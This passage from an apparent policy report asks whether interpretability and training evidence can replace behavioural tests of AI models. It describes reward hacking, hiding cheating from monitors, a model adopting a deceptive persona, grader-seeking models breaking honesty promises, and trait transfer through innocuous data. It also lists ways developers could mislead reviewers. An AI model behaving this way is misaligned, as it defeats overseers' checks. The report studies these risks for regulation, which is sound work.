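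In the experiment, the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common claim, that early layers were responsible for the behaviour, had a share of 41.1%, far below 80%. The next most common, that late layers were responsible, had 28.5%. In the median pair, the two circuits shared only 4% of their combined edges.

Mahale then tried to reduce the disagreement, and compared the results with those for random circuits of the same sizes.

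| Comparison | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| All claims together | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Same faithfulness metric | 59.4% | – |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Same circuit size, and size left out of the claim | 27.1% | 38.2% |

Standardising the metric lowered the flip rate more than standardising any of the other six choices, none of which lowered it by more than about 3 percentage points. Holding the circuit's size constant lowered it much more, but size is a result of the analysis, so a regulator would have to impose it.

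Among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones agree more often than the random ones, so the method does find something real about the model. Random circuits look better in the first row because those with 1,000 or more edges touch every component in the model, so they all lead to the same claim.

The discovered circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges also all led to the same claim. A regulator could therefore get perfect agreement by requiring very large circuits, but random circuits would produce perfect agreement too, so the agreement would reveal little about the model. The filing criterion needs a comparison with random circuits, because analysts can always agree on a claim that is vague enough.

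A third of the claims came from the smallest circuits, which had only 10 edges. These circuits chose correctly between the two names about half the time, roughly the same as guessing. A careful analyst would probably reject them as unfaithful, so counting them as defensible explanations exaggerates the disagreement. But removing all of them would raise the most common claim's share to 61% at most, which would still fail.

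The criterion also has a loophole. It requires a large share for the most common claim but doesn't require the developer to have filed that claim. A regulator would need to add that requirement.

These results all come from one small model and one task. Mahale had planned a replication on Pythia-160m, another small model, but had not run it when the paper appeared. A larger model has more components for analysts to disagree about, though it isn't clear that the flip rate would rise.

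### Why several explanations can fit one behaviour

Some of the disagreement is statistical noise. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeatedly resampled the prompts for three tasks and searched for the circuit again each time. The average overlap between two circuits was 56%, and it was lower in Llama models with a billion parameters than in GPT-2 small. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced this noise with a new way of scoring edges, which gave more stable circuits when they resampled the prompts.

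They also found a kind of disagreement that better scoring doesn't remove. GPT-2 small used almost entirely different circuits to make verbs agree with their subjects in two groups of sentence templates. Two analysts who chose templates from different groups could both be right, and there may be no single circuit for the task. An explanation should therefore specify the kinds of prompt it covers.

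Even unlimited data wouldn't single out one explanation if several fit perfectly, a problem known as non-identifiability. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed this in a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons, so they could check every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, with an average of 536 valid interpretations each as a set of logic gates. For example, a network could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which always give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

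The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the network's hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. It fell when the network had to learn several tasks at once, which is some reason to hope that large models are less ambiguous than toy ones. But *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, a language model contains several faithful circuits for the same task, with little overlap between them.

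Yavuz found something similar in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. In one test, a model had to identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King* before it could reach the answer, "Scar". Changing 12 neurons made it answer "Simba" instead. Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. A developer who reported only one of these subsets as the mechanism would have left out another that worked equally well.

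Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic view that an explanation needn't be unique as long as it predicts or controls behaviour. Physicists, for instance, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. This view works if the regulator only wants to know about situations where the explanations agree. But a developer who wants to skip a test is asking the regulator to rely on an explanation in untested situations, where two explanations that fit all the existing data may make different predictions.

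### Different circuits, same computation?

Analysts might also find circuits that differ only in unimportant ways. Bayat Makou and colleagues gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a simple copying task. After seeing a sequence such as A B C D and later A B C, the model had to predict D. Some prompts used common words and others rarer ones, and ACDC found different circuits for the different groups, 75 in all. But circuits found with one group of words generally worked on the others, and a core shared by most groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. The models seem to have redundant connections, and small differences in the prompts determine which of them ACDC keeps.

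Mahale tested whether this could explain the conflicting claims. If two circuits performed the same computation, they should tend to fail on the same sentences. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of sentences. But Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015, so knowing where one circuit failed barely helped predict where another would.

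This is fairly good evidence against interchangeable circuits, but it is weaker for the smallest and largest ones. The smallest circuits barely performed the task, and the largest were right about 95% of the time, so their few mistakes could fall on different sentences even if they worked in much the same way. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the words, while Mahale changed the method. Analysts who follow one protocol might therefore find interchangeable circuits even if analysts who choose their own methods don't.

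If two analysts find conflicting circuits, a reviewer can run each circuit on the other analyst's prompts. Each test should keep only the edges that the circuit's analyst selected. Many studies also keep every other edge that leaves the same components, which inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points in the copying task.

### Guidelines for auditors

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) starts from two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of how small networks learn a kind of multiplication. A third paper later showed that both accounts were partly right, but that the methods behind them had made them impossible to compare. A regulator who had read only one of the first two papers would have had no reason to doubt it.

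Lan and colleagues want researchers to build a shared platform for posting replications, failed experiments and criticisms, and to gradually turn these into guidelines for auditors. They also want tools that trace each claim back to the evidence and assumptions behind it. In their draft audit of an activation-patching study, the auditor checks that the corrupted prompts are realistic, reproduces some of the results, and repeats the analysis with other metrics, seeds and prompts.

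They illustrate it with an imaginary study of a model that reads descriptions of patients and flags possible heart attacks. The auditors reproduce the main results but reject the study because it measured only the probability of the label "urgent". Suppose a patch raises the probabilities of "urgent" and "not urgent" from 20% to 30% each, at the expense of irrelevant words. By the study's measure, the patched component matters, even though the patch hasn't changed the balance between the two labels. A guideline that required researchers to compare the labels would have prevented the mistake.

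Guidelines can therefore remove some bad choices, but Mahale's results suggest that fixing one choice leaves most of the disagreement. Mahale standardised the seven choices one at a time, so the effect of fixing several together is unknown. Fixing every choice would bring the flip rate to zero, but the agreement would then show only that the analysts had followed the same instructions.

Lan and colleagues argue that people should start drafting standards now, although critics may think the field is too young for them. They add that nobody should adopt or trust an audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice. A reviewer who must decide a request this year therefore has no accepted standard to apply.

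### What a qualified tool would have to demonstrate

Airbus had to qualify its proof tools before using them to replace tests, and a regulator could require the same of a tool for finding circuits. The tool would first have to recover known mechanisms. Researchers can make a test case by compiling a program they have written into the weights of a small transformer, so they know how the transformer works. Lan and colleagues also recommend InterpBench, a set of 86 partly artificial transformers with known circuits.

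Even in compiled models, the correct circuit depends on how the analyst replaces activations. Three discovery algorithms had appeared to fail on two such models. Miller and colleagues found that the answer key was based on replacing activations with zeros, while the algorithms replaced them with activations from other prompts. With a matching key, and two of the algorithms adapted to work on edges, all three recovered the circuits perfectly. A qualification test would therefore have to specify the replacement method as well as the correct circuit.

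The tool should also give stable results when the analyst changes the examples. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tentatively suggest an average overlap above 80% across at least 100 resampled datasets. The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) already reports the average overlap across three samples as a routine check.

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee instead. Its method leaves out a random selection of the examples, finds a circuit, and repeats this many times. It includes components that nearly always appear, excludes those that almost never do, and makes no decision about the rest. By the paper's formula, if each run drops 90% of the examples on average, and the method keeps only decisions that hold in more than 95% of runs, then no combination of five additions, removals or swaps of examples can change those decisions. This guarantee holds with a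 stated level of confidence and covers only changes to the examples. A regulator would have to test the metric, the replacement values and the analyst's other choices separately, as Mahale did.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes algorithms that provably return a faithful circuit. One of them also guarantees that removing any single component would make the circuit unfaithful. But a different circuit could have the same property, so two analysts could each have a valid proof and still reach different explanations.

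A regulator would also want evidence from models close in size to the one under review, since most of these results come from models with fewer than two billion parameters. The regulator should measure whether analysts agree on the claim that matters for its decision. For example, two analysts might find different circuits in a hospital's triage assistant, yet both correctly predict when it will fail to warn the nurse.

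None of these tests would be enough for the hidden-objective request, because circuit discovery starts from a behaviour the analyst can already produce with a prompt. The developer may have no example of such a behaviour, as with Grosse's features of high concern. The reviewer could borrow Mahale's criterion by having several analysts search the model independently and counting how many conclude that it has no hidden objective. But analysts with the same blind spot would all reach that conclusion, so the reviewer would also need to know how often they miss planted objectives.

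## Checking evidence from the training process

Analysts who disagree about how a model works may still agree on how its developer trained it. The developer in the hidden-objective request could therefore argue that the model probably has no hidden objective because nothing in its training would have produced one.

### What an applicant could submit

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The developer then usually fine-tunes it on examples of good answers and trains it with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

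Data records list what the model learned from. They can support a claim that the developer left something out of the training data, such as virology papers or the questions in a benchmark. They are weaker evidence about what the model can do, because the model might work out the contents of the missing papers from textbooks.

Reward records cover the RL tasks and the graders. Some graders are short programs that a reviewer can read, such as one that runs tests on the model's code. Others are language models that judge the answer. The developer can supply the judge's instructions and all its scores, but a reviewer can't determine from them exactly what the judge rewards.

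A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. A developer can test several checkpoints to find out when a trait appeared and whether it was still growing at the end. In an ablation run, the developer trains another model with one ingredient removed. If the trait disappears, the ingredient was probably its cause. Repeating a frontier run would cost as much as the original, so developers mostly run ablations on smaller models or a short final stage of training, and the reviewer has to assume that the result carries over to the full run.

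An applicant could also submit evidence that it never trained the model on a certain signal. For example, a monitor might read the model's reasoning for signs of cheating. If each warning lowers the reward, the model may stop cheating, or it may learn to cheat without setting off the monitor. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, explain that a monitor that works early in training can later miss cheating for this reason. They propose confining what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of weights, then deleting those weights after training. This also removed some cheating that the monitor had missed, though only in small models with simple monitors. A reviewer can trust a monitor more if it had no effect on training.

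### The incentives argument

Grosse's 2024 safety case sketches also include an early version of the argument from training, which he called incentives analysis. He was concerned with sabotage. Applied to a hidden objective, the argument would go roughly as follows.

1. A model starts as random numbers, so its traits come from training.
2. Pretraining teaches it to imitate many kinds of people, some of them dishonest, but doesn't give it a lasting aim of its own.
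3. RL strengthens traits that earn reward.
4. The developer has examined every source of reward and found none that paid the model for having a hidden objective.
5. The model is therefore unlikely to have one.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises, because RL might also strengthen traits that earn no reward, and fine-tuning on one subject might change how the model behaves on another. Researchers have tested both possibilities.

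### How Anthropic used training facts

In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would commit sabotage leading to a later catastrophe (Anthropic, 2025). It had previously published only sketches of such arguments. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) says the work took six months and required information from hundreds of people. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its policy didn't require the report for Opus 4's release, because Anthropic had already decided that the model was below the relevant capability threshold.

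Most of the evidence was behavioural, and Anthropic made no significant use of interpretability. It used facts about training mainly to decide how far to trust the tests. For example, it checked whether Opus 4 had trained on the material used to test it. Most of the public test sets were newer than the training data, and all contained canary strings, unique text that lets a developer find and exclude a document. But for one sycophancy test, the string wasn't in the test files themselves, so Anthropic couldn't be confident it had excluded them and left that test out of the report's argument. It also disclosed that RL had included a negligible number of examples from a system it used to generate tests.

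Checkpoints showed that, in rare contexts, an early version of Opus 4 took on the character of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's published research, probably because its training data included transcripts from that research. No grader had rewarded this behaviour, so a description of the rewards would not have revealed it. Anthropic largely eliminated the behaviour with further measures.

The report also covered reward hacking, where a model cheats to get a high score. Opus 4 sometimes wrote code that passed the tests without solving the problem. Anthropic detected less of this after taking countermeasures, but the model might have just become better at hiding it. Anthropic therefore compared two versions of an automated check, one that read only the model's reasoning and code comments and one that read everything, including the code. If the model had been learning to conceal its cheating, warnings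 from the first version should have fallen while warnings from the second stayed up. Instead, the two rose and fell together, which is decent evidence against that kind of concealment. Both versions could still miss cheating subtle enough to look like a legitimate solution.

Anthropic therefore considered how Opus 4's training might have gone wrong and looked for the results. This is a more cautious use of training evidence than arguing that the model was safe because training had given it no reason to be dangerous. It also added to the testers' work instead of replacing it.

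### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as recommending that AI enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

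A reviewer who searched the fine-tuning data for hostility to humans would have found only code, and even reading the code might not have helped. Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code to use in a class. Unlike the first model, this one didn't become broadly misaligned, so the apparent reason for writing the insecure code mattered as well as the code itself.

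Ordinary questions exposed the misalignment in most of these models. But Betley and colleagues also trained a version to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt, and it then gave misaligned answers to other questions mostly when the phrase was present. Testers who didn't know the phrase could have missed the problem, while someone who read the training data would at least have seen that the phrase always came with insecure code.

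People aren't yet good at predicting such side effects. The blog post *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* (megasilverfist, 2026) reports the results of a contest to predict them. A research group had fine-tuned models to have more or less of each of 24 traits, then measured how all 24 changed. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and about 0.85 was the best possible score, the winner's predictions scored 0.36. Counting its blank predictions as zeros would have lowered that to 0.28. An expert who predicts a model's traits from its training record is therefore probably doing better than guessing, but not by enough to justify dropping a test.

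### Traits passed on through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found an even less visible way for training data to change a model's behaviour. They told the model GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it write thousands of number sequences. They discarded anything that wasn't a plain sequence and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60% of its answers, up from 12% before the fine-tuning.

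They repeated this with a teacher that had become misaligned by learning to write insecure code, and removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its sequences. No reviewer could have found the misalignment by reading the sequences, but the student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of their test questions. Students of ordinary teachers almost never did.

The effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same or nearly the same weights. When they started from different weights, the trait usually didn't transfer. Cloud and colleagues proved, for a simple case, that if the two start out identical and the teacher is then changed slightly, one small step of training the student on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student in the same direction or leaves it unchanged.

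Anthropic's pilot report relies on a similar limit when it argues that Opus 4 is unlikely to cause harm by secretly poisoning its successors' training data, partly because the models would have to share a starting point and partly because the poisoned data would have to compete with ordinary data. That seems reasonable for a new model trained from scratch. But companies often train a model on text written by an earlier version of itself, which is the case where transfer works. Data records should therefore identify the model that wrote any synthetic text and the weights that model started from.

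### Traits that rise alongside reward

RL can also spread traits that the grader ignores. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that biologists use for natural selection:

change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

Here, s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive if the step favoured answers that show the trait. Suppose half of a model's answers are flattering, and a step makes each of those 10% more likely and each of the others 10% less likely. The share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 55%, and the covariance is 0.05. The covariance is the same whether the grader rewarded flattery or something that usually came with it.

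Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. The grader rewarded only correct answers, whether or not they matched the suggestion. The researchers varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10% to 90%, and trained three models for each setting. They then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one.

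A reviewer who read only the grader's code would have concluded that training rewarded correct arithmetic. To see the problem, the reviewer would also have had to notice that following the suggestion was an easy way to get the correct answer. This was obvious in a toy task with one kind of question, but it would be harder to spot in a frontier model's training, which includes many kinds of tasks, because the trait might correlate with reward in only some of them.

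The equation also offers some support for the incentives argument. In a simulation with a fixed list of possible answers, a trait couldn't spread if none of the answers showed it, however closely it was associated with reward. So if a developer could show that a model never displayed a trait during training, they could conclude that RL had nothing to amplify. But a sample of transcripts can't show that a trait never appeared, and someone has to know what the trait looks like to score it.

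For the same reason, the equation can't replace tests of the final model. It uses the probabilities after each step, so it accounts for a change that has already happened. A developer could use it to work out which answers increased a trait between two checkpoints, then remove the tasks responsible.

### Reward-seeking in o3

A model that has learned to do whatever its grader rewards is a harder problem for the incentives argument. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intends, this model behaves exactly like one that has learned to do what the developer intends. Both earn the same reward, so their training records would look the same.

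To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their graders. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks in which graders preferred one way of writing code and users preferred another. They gave a second copy documents with the preferences reversed. Neither style was better, and the documents didn't describe how AI models behave, so there was nothing to imitate. The measure was

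gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate when the grader opposes it

The gap would be negative for a model that follows its users and positive for one that follows its grader. Documents about the grader alone didn't work, because models tended to assume that everyone else shared the grader's preference. If the prompt had stated the preferences, a model might have recognised the test and chosen whatever it thought the testers wanted.

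Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models, one trained to please graders, one users and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. They then applied it to checkpoints from an o3 training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so these weren't the o3 that OpenAI released. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the checkpoints' preference for the grader grew as RL went on. Their preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

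They also gave the models coding tasks that required breaking an explicit promise to be honest. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while the other set reversed these roles.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
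| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so believing that the grader rewarded completion didn't make it less honest. Its behaviour changed when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who saw only the 9% rate might have concluded that the model valued honesty, when its honesty seems to have depended largely on its belief about the grader.

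Training that rewarded cheating had a similar effect on another model. The average gap was 33 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version trained to cheat on coding tests. A reviewer who finds frequent reward hacking in a training record should therefore look for reward-seeking elsewhere.

The results may not apply to every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose developer published checkpoints from before and after RL. He or she didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 probably went through much less RL than o3, so the two results may be compatible. Højmark and colleagues also say that their measurements apply only to the kinds of task they tested, and that they can't rule out that something about the documents favoured the grader. A reviewer therefore has good reason to ask for the experiment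 to be run on the model under review instead of relying on results from another model.

### Does varied training spread reward-seeking?

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a mathematical framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) calls it Trait Selection Decomposition. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when RL favours reward-seeking. Its hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

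A simple count shows why this could happen. If 10,000 training steps are divided equally among 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can be reinforced in up to 1,000 steps. With 1,000 kinds, that falls to 10. Working out what the grader rewards may be reinforced in all 10,000 steps in either case, so variety weakens the narrower tricks that compete with it. In the toy model, reward-seeking could take over even if it was very rare at the start of training, provided the tasks were varied enough.

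If the hypothesis is right, training on thousands of different tasks might make reward-seeking more likely. A record of such training could still look reassuring, because developers usually add more kinds of task when a model learns the wrong lesson from narrow training. The o3 results fit the hypothesis but don't test it, since later checkpoints had simply had more RL.

Sincerely trying to do what the developer wants would also work across many tasks if the graders were accurate, so variety might favour that strategy just as much. The outcome could depend on which of the two strategies was more common when RL began. The research group Geodesic uses another toy model to study how the starting checkpoint affects RL, including "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which traits that are already common gain the most. Reviewers therefore have a reason to request results from before RL as well as from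 the end.

### When the developer is wrong about its own training

All of this assumes that the records are complete and accurate. Even an honest developer can get them wrong, as Anthropic found during its pilot review.

Much of the case for Opus 4 relied on reading the model's reasoning, which is more informative if training has never pushed the model to make that reasoning look good. Anthropic disclosed that its training had applied some such pressure to both Opus 4 and its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, and had probably discouraged them from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. Internal miscommunications about this became clear only when METR, an outside organisation reviewing the report, asked questions. Anthropic has no strict policy against such pressure, but it moved away from it for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

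The report had other evidence that Opus 4 was bad at hiding its plans. When Anthropic gave the model a secret side task and let it reason at length, it could not avoid mentioning the task. So the discovery weakened the case but did not defeat it. But if Anthropic had asked to skip a test on the grounds that it had never trained the model's reasoning, the request would have relied on a false claim that some of its own staff may have believed.

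METR also saw passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. Other readers can't check, for example, the details of how Anthropic reduced reward hacking, and have to rely on METR's review and Anthropic's account. A regulator would need at least the access METR had, and the chance to question the people who ran the training.

### Proving that a run produced a model

A reviewer may also want proof that the records belong to the model under review. The easiest precaution is for the developer to send the regulator cryptographic fingerprints of its data, code and checkpoints during training. The developer can't then alter those files without being caught. But matching fingerprints don't show that the checkpoints were produced by training on that data.

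In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a way to check this called proof-of-learning. The developer saves checkpoints and the order in which it used the data. The verifier picks some stretches of training, reruns each from its starting checkpoint, and sees whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

The computing power a verifier needs depends on how small a deception it wants to catch. Suppose a developer divides a run into 10,000 equal stretches and falsifies 100 of them. A verifier who repeats 300 at random, using 3% of the original computing power, has about a 95% chance of picking at least one false stretch. If the developer falsified only one, the chance is 3%. Betley and colleagues made a model misaligned with only 6,000 examples, which could easily fit into one stretch of a frontier run. The verifier should therefore always repeat the final fine-tuning, where a small amount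 of data can have a large effect, and sample the rest.

The rounding differences that complicate proofs about networks also make matching difficult. The verifier has to tolerate small discrepancies. In 2022, Rui Zhang and colleagues showed that a cheat could exploit this tolerance to forge a proof with much less work than real training. Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh later controlled the rounding well enough to get identical results on different processors. The largest model they tried was a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters.

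A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check the training without repeating it. The developer proves that it carried out each step correctly without revealing the data or the weights. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. The verifier could check the proof in 130 milliseconds, but the developer took 15 minutes per training step to produce it. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years to prove, and large commercial language models have thousands of times as many parameters.

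These methods can at most establish that certain data and code produced certain weights. They don't reveal whether the data contained a trait that nobody could see, as Cloud and colleagues' number sequences did, or what a grader's scores taught the model. For now, a reviewer of a frontier model will probably have to make do with fingerprints, a few repeated stretches of training and interviews with staff.

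### Which claims training evidence can carry alone

Training evidence alone can be enough when the claim is about the training, such as that the developer excluded a set of documents, that benchmark questions didn't leak into the data, or that a monitor's warnings never affected the reward. Records are direct evidence for these claims, and a behavioural test is usually a poor substitute. For example, a model that fails to recite a benchmark question may still have trained on it.

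As with aviation's assurance levels, evidence of a careful process doesn't show how often the finished model fails. Even a short round of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, as 6,000 examples did with GPT-4o. Evidence that a new version differs from a tested one only by such fine-tuning, much as a generic tablet differs from the original only in known ways, therefore doesn't justify skipping tests whose results the fine-tuning might affect.

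For the hidden-objective request, a clean reward record is evidence against a hidden objective only if models with one are less likely to have a clean record. If 90% of models without a hidden objective and 60% of models with one have a clean record, finding a clean record lowers the earlier illustrative risk from 10% to 6.9%. If the hidden objective is to please the grader, the two percentages may be the same, because graders could have rewarded only good behaviour in both cases. The risk would then stay at 10%. Experiments on checkpoints could lower the risk further, but they are themselves behavioural tests.

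Training records can be more convincing as evidence of risk than as evidence of safety. If they show that graders often rewarded cheating, or that a monitor's warnings reduced the reward, the reviewer has a specific reason to distrust a good test result. The reviewer should then keep the weeks of simulated office work and add tests for any bad behaviour the training may have taught.

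## How developers and models could game a substitution

Anthropic's mistake about its own training seems to have been honest. But a developer that persuades a reviewer to accept other evidence in place of behavioural tests can save weeks of testing or avoid failing them, so some will be tempted to mislead. Companies also cheat on behavioural tests, so refusing all requests to substitute evidence wouldn't solve the problem.

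### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen and its brands Audi and Porsche sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that recognised an official emissions test. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during the test and weakened them in normal driving, when some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. These figures come from the US Environmental Protection Agency's summary *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. According to the official violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software checked the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. The steering wheel's position could help identify a test because nobody steers a car while it drives on rollers in a laboratory.

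Repeating the test wouldn't have exposed the cheating, because the cars would have detected the test every time. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the cheating came to light after researchers at West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation studied the cars' emissions in actual use in 2014. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a release from California's air regulator, CARB, says Volkswagen admitted the cheating when regulators demanded an explanation. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

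American rules already required carmakers to get approval for any alternative emissions strategy. Volkswagen hid its strategy and fooled the EPA for seven years, as Daly and Krisher (2015) reported for the Associated Press. A disclosure rule therefore needs independent measurement to check what companies disclose. A week after its first violation notice, the EPA (2015) told manufacturers that it might test any vehicle under conditions reasonably expected in normal use, without saying which driving cycles it would choose.

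Europe expanded both disclosure and on-road testing, in which portable equipment measures a car's exhaust as it drives. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1154* requires a manufacturer to give the approving authority a confidential file describing any conditions in which the emissions controls won't work as they do in the approval test. The file also lists the relevant software versions with their checksums, short codes used to detect changes to the software. The manufacturer must update this list when new software affects emissions, and the authority must keep the file for at least ten years.

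These rules also had weaknesses. National authorities applied the disclosure requirement differently, so the European Commission (2018) introduced a common format for the files and a common method for assessing them. A later Commission amendment required an indicator in the car that shows when a special emissions strategy is active. On-road tests also have published limits on driving conditions, and the Dutch research organisation TNO (2017) warned that emissions might rise outside those limits if manufacturers concentrated on keeping them low within them.

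An AI developer could file something similar, with fingerprints of the weights and a description of any filter or instruction that differs between testing and use. Volkswagen's case also supports looking inside a product, because an engineer who could read the software might have found the second set of controls without a road test, provided the engineer worked for the regulator.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

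The weak point in the approval of the 737 MAX was the safety analysis by Boeing, the applicant. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the airflow. False readings from a single sensor triggered MCAS on each of two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff produced.

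NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, explains that Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS input as a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter the input. Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser (the tail surface that MCAS controls) as MCAS would. It did not simulate the sensor failure, which on the real flights also shook the captain's control column and set off warnings about speed and altitude. Three crews faced the MCAS input and these warnings together, including one that landed safely the day before the first crash. Each crew responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

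JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by the FAA, NASA and nine non-US aviation authorities, traces the assumption to FAA guidance that test pilots should allow one second to recognise a fault and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move about 1.1 degrees, which a pilot should easily overcome. On the two accident flights, MCAS's first inputs lasted nine or ten seconds, which is about 2.5 degrees at the same rate, and MCAS then activated again.

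The review team found no studies that supported the four seconds. Unlike an airline pilot, a test pilot knows which fault is coming, and a NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the fault. But applicants had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so they could use an optimistic default without evidence.

The FAA was poorly placed to object because it had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing staff acting on its behalf, some of whom reportedly faced undue pressure. Details of MCAS reached separate groups in fragments, and Boeing made the system more powerful during development without consistently updating the safety documents. The House staff report blames faulty assumptions, a lack of transparency at Boeing and "regulatory capture" of the FAA. The technical reviews suggest more generally that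 an unchecked assumption can undermine an approval whether or not anyone intends to deceive. The reviewer in the hidden-objective case should therefore test the claim that a hidden objective would leave a trace, much as the FAA should have tested the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds.

### What a developer could do

A developer that wants to replace a behavioural test has at least six ways to mislead the reviewer.

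| Route | What the developer gains | What the reviewer sees | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving an easy property that doesn't rule out the harm | Credit for little work | A correct proof | A list of possible harms that someone else wrote before the proof arrived |
| Reporting the favourable analysis out of many | A clean result for a model that other analyses flagged | One careful, reproducible study | A plan registered in advance and a log of every analysis |
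| Training until a probe reads clean | A low reading, whether or not the fault has gone | A clean reading from a probe with a good record | Training records and a second method that the developer never had |
| Omitting records | Silence about a risky dataset or a bad checkpoint | A tidy file with no obvious gaps | Fingerprints lodged during training, computing accounts and staff interviews |
| Asking to skip only the tests that the model would fail | A release that a test would have stopped | A reasonable request about one test | A random chance of having to take the test anyway |
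| Influencing the pass threshold | A pass with the evidence it already has | A technical argument for a particular number | A record of who proposed the number and which results they had already seen |

Selective reporting can turn a fairly good method into a useless one. Suppose an analysis has a 60% chance of detecting a hidden objective, and the developer runs ten versions of it whose errors are independent. If the model has a hidden objective, the chance that at least one version misses it is 1 − 0.6^10, or 99.4%, so the developer can almost always find a clean result to report. The chance that all ten miss it is only 0.4^10, or about 0.01%. Real analyses share some of their errors, so both figures are extreme, but analysts' choices change results enough, as Mahale found with circuits, to give a developer plenty to pick from. A reviewer who reproduces the reported study will only confirm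 it, because the useful evidence is in the other nine versions.

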